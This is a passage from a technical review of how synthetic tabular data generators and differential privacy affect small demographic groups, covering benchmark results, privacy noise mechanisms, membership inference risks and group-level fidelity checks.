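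These results come from fairly large groups. The training data in the survey experiment included roughly 18,000 Black men and a similar number of Black women, and the small groups in the artificial populations had about 4,000 members. Separate models may perform much worse for a group of a few hundred people.

The study also did not test GANs or VAEs. Andrey and colleagues expect approximation and estimation errors to affect deep generators in similar ways, but with causes that are harder to establish, because nobody can list the distributions most of these networks can learn. The failures described in earlier sections seem to fit this account. A VAE whose code omits a group's structure acts like a model too simple for that group. A GAN that drops a group has usually failed in training, since the ideal solution includes every group.

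Training a separate generator for each group would help with both problems. A VAE trained on one group doesn't need to use its latent code to distinguish that group from others, so the penalty on information in the code can't erase the distinction. A GAN trained on one group can't replace that group's records with records from another. But the same failures could still affect smaller groups within each group, and each network would have far fewer records to learn from.

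### How GANs and VAEs compare with other generators

Tree-based generators usually work one column at a time. Panagiotou, Ronval and colleagues (2025) describe a typical procedure in *TABFAIRGDT*. For each column, the program fits a decision tree that sorts the real records into small sets, called leaves, by their values in the earlier columns. It then sends each partly finished synthetic record down the tree and draws the next value from the real values in the leaf it reaches. Synthetic members of A and B that reach the same leaf therefore draw from the same distribution. A tree can separate them by splitting on the group, but if the program chooses splits by overall improvement, it tends not to split off a small group, because doing so improves the overall result very little.

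Diffusion models learn to remove noise from a whole record at once, so they can use each column to help restore the others. One of them, TabSyn, uses a VAE to compress records into codes, generates new codes by diffusion and decodes them. The new codes should be less likely than random ones to miss a group, because the diffusion model learns where the real codes lie.

Tabular foundation models are networks trained in advance on many tables. They take records from a new table as examples and need little or no further training. This could help small groups, because the model has already learned the kinds of relations that tables often contain. However, the earlier training adds no facts about the group unless those tables included similar people.

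*TabStruct* (Jiang, Simidjievski and Jamnik, 2025) compares 13 generators on 29 datasets. For each column, it trains models on either real or synthetic data to predict that column from all the others, then compares their performance on real test records. The average score over all columns measures how well a generator preserves relations throughout the table, while the score for the outcome column measures how useful the data are for one prediction task. The paper rescales both scores between the worst and best performers on each dataset, so they are not percentages.

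*TabGift* (Li, Jiang and Ye, 2026) tested generators fitted to between 16 and 512 records, which is closer to the size of a small group. Its classification score is the AUROC obtained with synthetic data divided by the AUROC obtained with the real records alone. The table combines results from the 23 real-world datasets in the first benchmark and the 512-record test in the second.

| Generator | Type | All columns | Outcome column | AUROC ratio, 512 records |
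|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTGAN | GAN | 0.13 | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| TVAE | VAE | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Bayesian network | Graphical model | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.99 |
| ARF | Tree-based | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.94 |
| TabDDPM | Diffusion | 0.72 | 0.27 | 0.89 |
| TabSyn | Diffusion with a VAE | 0.73 | 0.76 | Not tested |
| TabEBM | Foundation model | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.96 |

CTGAN kept relations with the outcome nearly as well as TabSyn but did very poorly across the whole table. Testing it only by training a classifier would miss this weakness. TVAE was much better overall, though still behind the diffusion models.

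The ranking changed when the generators were trained on only 512 records. The Bayesian network did best of those in the table, and TabDDPM was no better than TVAE. These differences are uncertain, since the scores varied considerably and the classification test used only seven datasets. Li and colleagues do not make clear whether they trained the classifiers on the real records as well as the synthetic ones. If they did, the ratios probably understate the differences between generators.

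Neither benchmark reports results by demographic group, so a generator could improve its score while getting worse for a small group.

Foundation models have improved quickly, but most still do worse than the best generators trained on a single table. *TabFORGE* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found this when it compared 23 generators on 45 datasets. The paper's own foundation model was the exception, scoring 0.64 across all columns against TabSyn's 0.57. TabDiff, another diffusion model, lost more quality than other generators when trained on less data, so a generator that ranks high on a large table may not do so when trained on one small group. This benchmark does not report results by demographic group either.

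The gap between generators also depends on the table. On a dataset of bank customers, CTGAN scored 0.66 across all columns, close to TabSyn's 0.70 and TabFORGE's 0.72. SMOTE, a much older method that interpolates between neighbouring real records, ranked first overall for predicting the outcome. But its output resembled the training data more closely than new real records did, which suggests it partly copies real people's records.

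*Trees to Flows and Back* (2026) tested a generator related to diffusion models and guided by a decision tree. The generator's output was closer to the real data than that of CTGAN, TVAE and TabDDPM on four of five tables, and it ran twice as fast as TabDDPM. The paper measures accuracy, distance, correlations and running time, but does not report any of them for separate groups.

A few comparisons divide their results by group or class. Golob and colleagues measured the gap in decisions between demographic groups, but reported fidelity and accuracy only for the whole table. On Adult, a table of American incomes, the average distance between real and synthetic column pairs was 0.047 for MST, 0.057 for a generator built on the foundation model TabPFN, 0.103 for a diffusion model and 0.597 for DECAF, a GAN. The order was different for prediction, where a classifier trained on TabPFN's output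 had an AUROC of 0.846, close to the 0.863 from real data, and one trained on MST's output had 0.742.

On COMPAS, with no fairness correction, the demographic parity gap was 0.338 with TabPFN's data and about 0.22 with the diffusion models' data. A large gap may match one in the real records or result from distortion by the generator, so this measure alone cannot show which generator reproduces the groups better.

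Devic and colleagues report fidelity by outcome class. CTGAN's average Wasserstein distance was 0.128 for the minority class and 0.103 for the majority, a much smaller gap than TVAE's. CTGAN samples rare values more often, which may have helped. However, its average error in the correlations between columns was 11.5%, compared with 6.5% for TVAE. The diffusion model had lower distances for both classes, which is some evidence that its advantage extends to small sets of records.

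*MedEqualizer* examined intersections of race, age, sex and survival in hospital records. CTGAN produced too few white patients who survived, especially older women, while HealthGAN produced almost the right number and medGAN produced enough or too many. The underrepresented group was therefore not always a minority. The three GANs misrepresented different groups despite being trained on the same data, so knowing that a generator is a GAN is not enough to predict which groups it will get wrong.

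### Matching the generator to the group and the use

For a new table about people, current benchmarks give little reason to start with CTGAN. A diffusion model is a sensible first choice for a large table, and TVAE is a reasonable simpler baseline. If the publisher needs a formal privacy guarantee, Golob and colleagues recommend generators based on counts, such as MST. They recommend TabPFN when no guarantee is needed, since it uses the real table as its examples. These recommendations are based on results for whole tables, so the analyst still has to compare the candidates for each group.

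If a group has several thousand records, it is worth fitting both a shared model and a separate one. The separate model is more likely to help when the relationships between variables in the group differ from those in the majority. For example, if only 60% of B's job holders repaid, B would need either its own model or a shared model that lets repayment depend on both group and job.

A more flexible shared model can give part of the same improvement. Andrey and colleagues also tested GreedyBayes, a version of PrivBayes without privacy noise, and let each column depend on up to two, three or four others. Raising the limit from two to four in the shared model reduced the distance for Black men from 15.58 to 10.06. Training a separate model for each group, with the limit still at four, reduced it further to 4.01.

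With only a few hundred records, a shared model that includes the group as a column or condition is probably safer. If the analyst wants a separate model, a Bayesian network or a foundation model seems a better choice than a GAN. Strong privacy protection is another reason to use a shared model. At the strictest privacy setting in the survey experiment, separate PrivBayes models raised the AUROC loss for Black men from 2.50 to 3.84.

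Training a separate model for each group quickly becomes impractical when groups are defined by combinations of attributes. Two sexes, five ethnic groups and four age bands make 40 groups, so a table of 10,000 people has an average of 250 per group and far fewer in the smallest. A large, distinctive group can still have its own model while the others share one, and each group's synthetic records can come from whichever model reproduces that group better.

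What counts as "better" should depend on how the table will be used. If people will use it to train a classifier for a known outcome, the analyst should compare the loss of AUROC in each group on real test records. If researchers will study many different questions, distances over pairs and larger sets of columns are more informative, as are tests that predict each column from the others. When these measures lead to different choices and both uses matter, the publisher can release a separate table for each, as long as the privacy protection covers both releases together.

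## Adding differential privacy

Ordinary GAN or VAE training does not prevent the model from closely reproducing a real record. Publishers often check that synthetic rows are not too close to real ones, but *Limits of Per-Group Privacy Gates for Synthetic Tables* (Tapre, 2026) cites an attack on such checks that reconstructed 78% to 100% of the outliers in the training data. Differential privacy adds noise to limit what any attack can reveal about one person, but the noise usually distorts small groups most.

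### Attacks on unusual people

In a membership inference attack, the attacker has someone's record and uses the synthetic table to try to work out whether the generator was trained on that record. A successful attack can by itself reveal a secret, for example if every patient in the real table has HIV. *Finding Connections* (2026) treats a successful attack as a sign that the synthetic data preserve information too faithfully.

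Unusual people are easier targets because fewer others resemble them. An attack called DOMIAS compares how common a record is in the synthetic table with how common it is in a reference sample. If half the population shares a profile, an exact copy of one person hardly changes how common that profile is in the table. But if a profile normally occurs once in 100,000 people and appears once in 10,000 synthetic rows, it is ten times as common as expected, which gives the attacker some reason to suspect that the training data included a person with that profile. *Risk-Equalized Differentially Private Synthetic Data* (Asiaee, Yan and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that such attacks are more accurate against rare individuals, even under differential privacy with a moderate privacy budget.

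Tapre, who develops a commercial product in this field, tested several generators on a table of bank customers in which one outcome class made up 3% of the training records. Tapre then ran an attack that looked for people whose records were unusually close to a synthetic row. When the interpolation method SMOTE balanced the two classes, the attack exposed about 31% of the small class but only 6% of the whole training set, after allowing for false alarms. CTGAN and TVAE leaked almost nothing. TVAE's low leakage may be partly because it produced at most two rows from the small class per table, when about 136 would have matched that class's share of the training data.

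An overall leak rate can hide the exposure of a small group. If an attack exposes everyone in a group with 3% of the records and nobody else, the overall leak is 3%, so a publisher who tolerates 5% would approve the table. *Subgroup Membership Inference Audits of Differentially Private Synthetic Text* (2026) studies attacks aimed at a chosen group, but small groups are hard to test. Tapre calculates that, with a 5% tolerance, a group needs 49 members for a leak at the limit to have a 95% chance of producing even one hit, and 152 for a safe group to pass 95% of the time. A table that withstands one attack may also fail against another. In *Ensembling Membership Inference Attacks Against Tabular Generative Models*, Ward and Wang (2025) found that no single attack was best across generators and datasets.

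### The guarantee and the meaning of epsilon

Differential privacy holds against every attack, including those that nobody has invented yet. Let D be the real table, D′ the same table with one person added or removed, and M the random procedure that turns a table into synthetic data. M is differentially private if, for every such pair of tables and every set S of possible outputs,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

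Epsilon (ε), also called the privacy budget, limits how much one person's data can change the probability of any output. Delta (δ) is a tiny allowance for exceeding that limit, and some methods set it to zero.

Suppose δ is zero and an attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that a particular person is in the table. After seeing the output, the attacker can be at most 52.5% sure if ε is 0.1, 73% if it is 1, and 99.3% if it is 5. A large ε therefore guarantees little privacy, although real attacks may be much less successful than this limit allows.

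Privacy budgets add up, so a publisher who releases one result at ε = 0.1 and another at ε = 0.9 has used a total of ε = 1. Angelozzi and Arcolezi (2026) explain in *Where to Intervene?* that further processing does not add to this total if it does not use the real data again. A differentially private generator can therefore produce any number of records without using more of the budget.

### Noisy counts in PrivBayes

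The graphical model PrivBayes uses part of its privacy budget to choose which columns to link. It then counts how often their values occur together and adds noise to every count. Adding or removing one person changes a count by 1, so the noise comes from a Laplace distribution with a standard deviation of √2/ε.

At ε = 0.1, the standard deviation of the noise is about 14, which is 28% of a group of 50 but only 0.3% of a group of 5,000. If the generator needs 20 tables of counts and divides the same budget equally among them, each gets ε = 0.005 and the standard deviation rises to 283, more than five times the size of the smaller group.

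The noise can make some counts negative, and PrivBayes replaces these with zero, which inflates small groups. Suppose a table has 100 cells for each of two groups. The larger group has 50 people in every cell, while the smaller has one person in half of its cells and none in the rest. At ε = 0.1, an empty cell gets an average count of 5, because the positive errors remain and the negative ones become zero. The smaller group grows from 50 to about 526, and its share of the table rises from 1% to 9.5%. The larger group stays at about 5,000. Roughly nine tenths of the smaller group's apparent members come from noise, so the relations among its attributes nearly disappear.

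### Noisy gradients in DP-WGAN

DP-WGAN is a Wasserstein GAN trained with DP-SGD, a private version of the usual training method. For each real record, the computer calculates a gradient g, which describes how that record would change the critic's weights. It shortens any gradient longer than a limit C:

clipped g = g × min(1, C / ‖g‖)

It then sums the clipped gradients and adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σC, where σ is a multiplier the analyst chooses. The generator needs no noise of its own because it learns only from the critic.

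Clipping weakens the influence of records that the critic handles badly, which may come disproportionately from a small group. Suppose a batch has 495 majority records with gradients of length 1 and five minority records with gradients of length 10, and each group's gradients all point in one direction. Before clipping, the gradients sum to a length of 495 for the majority and 50 for the minority. Clipping with C = 1 reduces the minority's sum to 5 and leaves the majority's unchanged. If σ is also 1, the noise is 20% of the minority's sum but only 0.2% of the majority's.

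Each training step also uses some of the privacy budget, so a strict budget ends training early. The critic may then have too few steps to learn to detect that a group is missing from the generated records.

### Noisy votes in PATE-GAN

PATE-GAN divides the real records among several discriminators, called teachers, so that each person's record reaches only one of them. The teachers vote on whether generated records look real, and PATE-GAN adds noise to the votes. Another discriminator, the student, learns from the noisy votes, and the generator trains against the student. Each person's record can affect only one teacher's votes, so noise can easily hide its influence.

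Dividing the data leaves each teacher with few members of a small group. If 50 people are spread at random among 100 teachers, about 60 teachers get none of them. Those teachers will probably classify a generated member of the group as fake because their training data contain no real ones. The majority vote then trains the generator to avoid producing members of the group, even if the noise is small. If the group had 5,000 members, each teacher would get about 50.

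### Group sizes and accuracy in Ganev's experiments

In *Robin Hood and Matthew Effects*, Ganev, Oprisanu and De Cristofaro (2022) compared all three generators. Their tests of demographic groups used American income records (Adult) and Texas hospital discharges. They varied the smaller sex's share of the records from 1% to 50%, kept the outcomes balanced within each sex, and trained generators with epsilons from 0.01 to 100 and without differential privacy. For each setting, they trained ten generators and drew ten synthetic tables from each. They trained classifiers on these tables and tested the classifiers on real records.

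"Robin Hood and Matthew Effects: Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Synthetic Data" reports that PrivBayes made group sizes more equal as epsilon fell, and attributes this to the removal of negative counts. It calls this a Robin Hood effect. PATE-GAN widened the gap, which the paper calls a Matthew effect. When the smaller sex made up less than 10% of the Adult data or 25% of the Texas data, PATE-GAN generated almost no records of that sex, except at an epsilon of 0.01. DP-WGAN roughly preserved the group shares when epsilon was above 0.1, but at lower values it trained for only a few steps and the shares looked random.

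Classifiers lost more accuracy on the sex with fewer records, whether the generator had made too many or too few records for that sex. Ganev and colleagues also examined intersections of age, sex and race with at least 25 members. Classifiers lost accuracy on nearly every intersection, and the results varied most for small ones. A publisher who checked only the number of synthetic records from each group would therefore miss much of the damage PrivBayes did.

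PATE-GAN also created a false link between sex and outcome at ε = 0.1 and below. The researchers had balanced the real data so that the two were unrelated. A classifier trained on the synthetic data could learn this link and treat the sexes differently without any basis in the real data.

Some of PATE-GAN's failures occur without privacy noise. In a test on handwritten digits, the researchers cut the number of eights to a tenth, and PATE-GAN produced no eights even without differential privacy. It still did much better than DP-WGAN on digits overall, so its problems with tabular data do not show that noisy votes are always worse than noisy gradients.

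### Fairness of classifiers trained on private data

In *Can You Fake It Until You Make It?*, Cheng, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2021) studied classifiers trained on private synthetic images. According to Ganev and colleagues, these classifiers became much less accurate and more influenced by the majority, but measures of group unfairness did not get worse. In *An Analysis of the Deployment of Models*, Pereira, Kshirsagar and colleagues (2021) cite the study as evidence that private synthetic images can increase disparities. The two accounts are compatible if the majority's greater influence counts as a disparity, since the gap between groups can stay the same while decisions get worse for everybody.

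Pereira and colleagues' own results on Adult show that a narrower gap can be misleading. A classifier trained on real data predicted a high income for 6% of women and 22% of men. Training on PrivBayes data at ε = 0.1 lowered these figures to 3% and 14%, which narrowed the demographic parity gap from 16 to 11 percentage points. But the share of high-income women the classifier correctly identified also fell, from 41% to 12%, and the share of high-income men fell from 53% to 27%. Classifiers also usually looked fairer on synthetic test records than on real ones.

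*Assessment of Differentially Private Synthetic Data for Utility and Fairness* (2023), a larger study by the same team, tested seven private generators. The table gives results for the Adult dataset at ε = 5, measured on real people's records. MWEM PGM and MST generate data from noisy counts, while DP-GAN adds noise to gradients.

| Training data | AUROC | Women predicted to have high income | Men predicted to have high income | Parity gap (points) | Gap in true positive rates (points) |
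|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.892 | 5.5% | 24.4% | 19 | 17 |
| MWEM PGM | 0.850 | 4.2% | 20.9% | 17 | 21 |
| MST | 0.836 | 3.2% | 11.5% | 8 | 4 |
| PrivBayes | 0.846 | 0.4% | 5.5% | 5 | 9 |
| DP-GAN | 0.667 | 19.9% | 54.5% | 35 | 53 |
| PATE-GAN | 0.210 | about 0% | about 0% | 0 | 0 |

PATE-GAN has no gap because the classifier trained on its data predicted a high income for almost nobody. The classifier was still 89% accurate for women because most of them have lower incomes. A lender using this classifier would refuse almost everyone and still satisfy both demographic parity and equalised odds.

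The methods based on counts did better, which is consistent with *Evaluating the Fairness Impact of Differentially Private Synthetic Data*, where MST came close to non-private data in both fairness and accuracy. More recent work on tabular data has therefore concentrated on these methods. Angelozzi and Arcolezi tested AIM and MST on four datasets at epsilons from 0.05 to 20, then applied standard fairness corrections to the resulting classifiers. With AIM, the corrections reduced the gap in true positive rates by 0.12 on average and the demographic parity gap by 0.09, but increased the accuracy gap by 0.02. A correction can equalise decisions without restoring the information the generator lost about a group. The study compared only two groups at a time, so its results don't cover intersections of groups.

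Archbold, Hassan and Cheung (2026), in *Not All Minorities Are Equal*, tested a private diffusion model on two collections of face photographs. They measured how much AUROC fell for each attribute when a classifier was trained on images from the private model instead of a non-private one. On FairFace, which has labels for race, sex and age, rarer groups lost more at ε = 10, with a correlation of −0.73 between a group's share and its loss. At ε = 1 the correlation was close to zero, but the average AUROC had fallen to 0.51, barely above chance, so no group had much left to lose. On CelebA the correlation was weak at both settings, and some common attributes, such as eyeglasses, also lost a lot, perhaps because they occupy only a small part of the face.

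### Why the most exposed people lose most

Differential privacy hides each person's influence on the synthetic data, but the generator can learn a group's patterns only from its members. In a large group, enough members share a pattern that the generator can learn it without relying on any one of them. A very small group has too few members for this, so hiding each person's influence also hides the group's patterns.

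By definition, when δ = 0, removing one person from the training data changes the probability of any output by at most a factor of e^ε, so removing five changes it by at most e^(5ε). At ε = 0.1, that factor is 1.65. If a generator would show a pattern in 10% of its runs without these five people, it can show the pattern in at most 16.5% of runs when they are included, even if all five have it. No generator with this guarantee can reproduce the pattern reliably, however good its design. For 50 people the factor is 148, so the guarantee restricts the generator far less and the generator's quality matters more.

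People in very small groups are thus among the easiest to detect without differential privacy and the hardest to represent with it. Asiaee and colleagues propose protecting them even more. Their method uses part of the privacy budget to estimate how unusual each record is, then reduces the influence of unusual records on the generator. In simulated data this made attacks on outliers much less successful, but the gains on real data varied. The generator also learns less from people with unusual records, so the method worsens the trade-off between privacy and representation for any small group whose members it classifies as outliers.

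One response is to use a looser privacy budget. At ε = 10, the noise in a single count has a standard deviation of only 0.14, but the guarantee allows one person's data to change the probability of an output by a factor of up to about 22,000. Publishers who accept this rely mainly on evidence that known attacks fail. In Tapre's tests, an MST-style generator kept leakage within the tolerated limit at ε = 8, but the tests covered only two attacks and one table. A looser budget may not restore quality either. Angelozzi and Arcolezi found that classifiers trained on MST's data still performed well below the non-private ones even as ε rose.

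A publisher can also set aside part of the budget for group counts. Suppose the total is ε = 1 and the publisher uses 0.1 to count 40 groups that do not overlap. Because each person belongs to only one group, all 40 counts together use only 0.1, and the noise in each has a standard deviation of 14. The remaining 0.9 goes to the generator, which makes the noise in its own counts about 11% larger. The publisher can then request the right number of records from each group, which prevents the changes in group size that PrivBayes and PATE-GAN cause. But correct counts do not restore the relations within a group. For a group of 50, even the count may be too noisy unless it gets more of the budget.

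A generator can learn general patterns from public data before it trains on private records, so it uses its privacy budget only for what the private records add. Archbold and colleagues' model first learned from 100,000 computer-rendered faces, yet rarer groups in FairFace still lost more at ε = 10. Public data help a small group only if they include similar people. Otherwise the generator may fill the gaps with the majority's patterns. The privacy guarantee does not cover anyone whose records are in the public data.

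### Choosing epsilon from the smallest group

An epsilon chosen for the average record can leave a small group with nothing but noise. The publisher should instead start with the smallest group that users need to study and decide how much error they can accept. If a generator divides its budget equally among m tables of counts, and the noise in a count of n people should have a standard deviation no larger than a fraction r of that count, then

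ε ≥ √2 × m / (r × n)

The table gives the smallest suitable epsilon when r is 10%.

| People in the count | One table of counts | Twenty tables of counts |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.28 | 5.7 |
| 400 | 0.035 | 0.71 |
| 1,000 | 0.014 | 0.28 |
| 5,000 | 0.003 | 0.06 |

The count that matters is often much smaller than the group. The lender's table has 1,000 applicants from group B, but only 80 of them have a steady job and default. With 20 tables, keeping the noise to 10% requires ε = 3.5 for that count, compared with ε = 0.28 for the whole group. These figures are only a rough guide, because methods that use normally distributed noise can divide the privacy budget more efficiently.

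No such formula exists for GANs, so the publisher can train the generator several times at each epsilon on an artificial table with similar group sizes, or on a similar public table. Running these trials on the real table and keeping the best result would use more of the privacy budget. For the same reason, the group sizes that guide the choice should come from public statistics where possible.

The publisher then compares the epsilon the group needs with the largest one that the people in the data, the law and the publisher's own rules allow. If the group needs a larger epsilon, the publisher can use fewer tables of counts, merge the group with a similar one, or collect more records. If none of these is acceptable, the publisher should leave out detail about the group and tell users about the omission, since they could otherwise mistake noise for facts about its members.

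## Checking whether groups and their combinations survived

Tests of new generators often don't check groups. *A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data* (2026) found that only two of seven representative papers on generating tables evaluated fairness. The publisher of a synthetic table therefore usually has to do this check.

A good match for the whole table is weak evidence that the groups survived, because errors in different groups can cancel out. In the loan data, a generator could give steady jobs to 84% of group A instead of 80%, and to 4% of group B instead of 40%. Overall, 76% of applicants would still have a steady job, as in the real table. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026) warns of the same problem with artificial survey respondents, where a sample can match the population's average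 and be wrong for every subgroup.

### Counting each group

The simplest check compares each group's share of the synthetic table with its share of the real one. Bhanot and colleagues use a measure called log disparity:

log disparity = ln (odds of the group in the synthetic data / odds in the real data)

The odds are the group's share divided by everyone else's share. For a small group, the log disparity is close to the logarithm of the synthetic share over the real share. If group B falls from 10% of the table to 5%, its log disparity is −0.75, and the logarithm of the ratio of its shares is −0.69. Because the measure uses odds, group A, which makes up the rest of the table, has exactly the opposite log disparity, +0.75.

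Bhanot and colleagues count a group as adequately represented if the ratio of the odds is between 0.9 and 1.11. They call it highly under-represented if the ratio is below 0.8 and highly over-represented if it is above 1.25. They apply these thresholds to every group and every combination of the protected attributes.

In HealthGAN's copy of intensive-care records from a Boston hospital, white and Asian patients were highly over-represented, while Black patients and patients who died were highly under-represented. Checking combinations of attributes located the errors more precisely, showing, for example, that the surplus of white patients was concentrated among men over 80. The copy of the American sleep survey had 12,806 men and 17,194 women, close to the real 13,135 and 17,391, and its age groups also looked right. Only the combination of age and sex revealed that it had too few women aged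 75 and over and too many men aged 25 to 34.

### Allowing for chance

Even a perfect generator doesn't reproduce every count exactly. If it draws 10,000 records at random and a group's true share is 0.5%, the group will have 50 records on average, with a standard deviation of about 7. The count will be off by 20% or more about one time in six.

| Expected members in 10,000 rows | Chance of being off by at least 10% | Chance of being off by at least 20% |
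|---|---|---|
| 20 | 74% | 43% |
| 50 | 52% | 18% |
| 200 | 16% | 0.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | almost none |

Fixed bands therefore mislabel small groups and can be too lenient with large ones. A group of 2,000 could lose 140 members and still count as adequately represented, although a loss that large would almost never happen by chance.

Bhanot and colleagues partly solve this by adding a significance test. For large enough samples, they compute

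z = (p_S − p_R) / √( p(1 − p)/n_S + p(1 − p)/n_R )

where p_S and p_R are the group's synthetic and real shares, n_S and n_R are the sizes of the two tables, and p is the share in both tables combined. For small samples they use Fisher's exact test. They also apply the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected proportion of false alarms among the groups flagged.

A group that passes the test may still have lost members. If 50 of 10,000 real records belong to the group, the shortage is significant only if a synthetic table of the same size contains 32 or fewer members, even without the correction. A generator that produces 25% too few members on average would fail the test only about one time in five.

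Drawing more tables from the same generator reduces the effect of chance. Over 20 tables of 10,000 rows, a perfect generator's average count for this group would have a standard deviation of only 1.6. If the observed average is 41 and the counts have a standard deviation of 6.4, the 95% interval for the generator's true average is about 38 to 44. This excludes 50, so the shortage is not just due to random sampling from the generator.

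The extra tables make the estimate of the generator's behaviour more precise, but they add no information about the population. With 50 people among 10,000 real records, the group's true share could plausibly be anywhere from 0.38% to 0.66%. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) cites work showing that ordinary confidence intervals become badly wrong when analysts treat synthetic records as real, because the intervals leave out the uncertainty in the fitted generator.

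### Distances within a group

An analyst can check the contents of a group's records by computing the total variation distance between the real and synthetic records, first for single columns and then for combinations of columns. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) describes a measure that averages this distance over combinations of one to five columns, using real records that the generator did not train on.

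In the loan table where group B lost the link between job and repayment, the distance for those two columns is 0.288 within B but only 0.029 across the whole table, because B makes up a tenth of the records.

Small samples also make distances larger. If a pair of columns has 16 equally common combinations, two random samples of 50 real people from the same population will be about 0.31 apart on average. For samples of 5,000, the distance is about 0.03. An analyst who compared these raw figures would wrongly conclude that the generator was ten times worse for the smaller group. A fairer comparison uses a baseline, the distance between two sets of real records from the group with the same numbers of people. Only the excess over that baseline is evidence of generator error.

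In its *CRC Research Acceleration Bundle*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) scores synthetic data by comparing its error with that of a random sample of the real data. A score of 5% means that the synthetic table differs from the real one about as much as a random 5% of the real rows would. CTGAN scored between 1% and 5%, TVAE about 3%, and a method based on decision trees between 22% and 40%. The entries used different sets of columns, so small differences between scores mean little. If the loss were equal in every group, TVAE's output would describe a group of 1,000 people about as accurately as a random sample of 30 of its members would. It is probably less accurate for some groups, but the overall score doesn't show which ones.

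Data recorded over time need their own measure. Bhanot and colleagues compared average sleep patterns using correlation and the share of time steps at which the real and synthetic averages moved in the same direction. They then divided each group's result by everyone else's and took the logarithm. The synthetic data did badly on correlation for people aged 75 and over. However, this group's real sleep time hardly varied across the week (11.5 to 12.5 hours in a 30-hour window, against 11.5 to 14.5 for the youngest group), and the synthetic averages were close to the real ones. When a pattern is nearly flat, small random errors can lower the correlation sharply. Bhanot and colleagues did not test these results for significance, so the failure may be less serious than it looks.

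This objection about sample size applies less to their third dataset, which contains insurance claims for more than 280,000 children. HealthGAN reproduced the history of five of the seven conditions, including seizures and sleep disorders, much less well for Asian children than for others.

### Missing and invented combinations

Two different failures can produce the same distance. The generator may leave out combinations of attributes that real people have, or it may invent combinations that nobody has. Precision and recall separate them:

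precision = share of synthetic records whose combination exists in the real population

recall = share of real people whose combination appears in the synthetic data

In *Generating Feasible and Diverse Synthetic Populations Using Diffusion Models*, Tang, Lu and Feng (2025) applied both measures to a South Korean travel survey. They treated its 1,066,319 people as the whole population and trained a diffusion model on about 5% of them. Across 13 columns, the population had 264,005 different combinations of values. The training sample contained only 11.7% of these, but those combinations covered 56% of the people in the population.

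| Source of records | Precision | Recall | Different combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the training sample | 100% | 56% | 30,820 |
| Wasserstein GAN, most precise version | 89% | 74% | 152,031 |
| VAE, version with highest recall | 74% | 82% | 334,569 |
| Diffusion model | 81% | 84% | 288,862 |

The GAN and VAE figures come from *A Deep Generative Model for Feasible and Diverse Population Synthesis* (Kim and Bansal, 2022), which added penalties to both generators to reduce invented combinations. The GAN produced fewer invented combinations than the VAE but missed more people. The VAE produced more combinations than the population had, so a large variety of records does not show that a generator covers everyone.

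Analysts should calculate both measures for each group. If a generator leaves out a group with 1% of the population, overall recall falls by at most one percentage point. People count as covered if their combination appears even once, so a combination shared by 500 people could shrink to a single record without lowering recall. *Feasible and Novel Synthetic Population Generation with Tabular and Sequential Travel Attributes* (2026) therefore adds versions of the measures that check whether combinations occur in the right proportions.

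Exact matching does not work for columns such as income, where almost every value is different. Other versions of precision and recall count a record as covered if the other dataset contains a similar one. Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*, showed that earlier versions could fail to recognise two identical distributions, and proposed replacements called density and coverage. Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, tested these and five other pairs of measures on artificial data with known answers, and every measure failed many of the tests. None could reliably detect a large difference in one column among many identical ones, and an error affecting a small group might look like this. Many of the scores still depended on the number of records even when there were around 10,000.

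Räisä and colleagues advise against using these measures to judge whether a generator is good in absolute terms. The measures are safer for comparing generators on the same group with the same number of records.

### Training a classifier to tell real from synthetic

Another check combines the group's real and synthetic records and trains a classifier to tell them apart. If it cannot, the two sets are similar in every way the classifier can detect. The usual score is the propensity mean squared error:

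pMSE = (1/N) Σ (p̂ᵢ − c)²

Here N is the number of records, p̂ᵢ is the estimated probability that record i is synthetic, and c is the share of records that are synthetic. The score is zero when the classifier cannot distinguish real records from synthetic ones at all. With equal numbers of real and synthetic records, the worst score is 0.25.

The result depends heavily on the classifier. *SynthEval* (2024), a program for testing synthetic tables, uses logistic regression by default. In the loan table with the lost link, a logistic regression on job and repayment alone would score exactly zero for group B, because each column has the right average. Adding an interaction term, which lets the effect of one column depend on the other, would raise the score to 0.024.

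This is still only a tenth of the worst score, although the link has disappeared. *Adapting deep generative approaches for getting synthetic data with realistic marginal distributions* (2021) shuffles the real and synthetic labels to estimate the score that chance would produce. For group B, with 1,000 real and 1,000 synthetic records, shuffling gives about 0.0004, so the actual score is about 60 times the chance level. *General and specific utility measures for synthetic data* (2016) derives a similar baseline for logistic regression from the score that a correct generator would get.

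The baseline matters most for small groups. With 50 real and 50 synthetic people and a classifier that fits 16 equally common combinations separately, chance alone gives a score of about 0.04, which is higher than group B's score for a lost relationship. The classifier should also be tested on records it did not train on. *SynthEval* does this by dividing the data into five parts and predicting each part with a classifier trained on the other four. If a flexible classifier can tell real records from synthetic ones, the analyst should check which columns it used, since it may have relied on a harmless difference, such as people rounding their real incomes to the nearest thousand.

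### Checking logical rules

A synthetic record can be impossible even if its group's averages look right. For example, Sen, Task and colleagues (2023) point out in *Diverse Community Data for Benchmarking Data Privacy Algorithms* that an age of six limits a person's possible marital status. The analyst can write down such rules and count the synthetic records in each group that break them. Five such records are 10% of a group of 50, but only 0.05% of a table of 10,000.

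Generators often break the logical rules that relate columns to each other. Long, Xu and Brintrup (2025) found in *Evaluating Inter-Column Logical Relationships in Synthetic Tabular Data Generation* that existing methods frequently failed to preserve hierarchies, date sequences and arithmetic relationships in industrial records. In *Preserving logical and functional dependencies in synthetic tabular data* (2024), TVAE preserved about 57% of the logical dependencies in one dataset and CTAB-GAN preserved under 1%, but neither preserved any in the other datasets. The diffusion model TabDDPM did consistently better.

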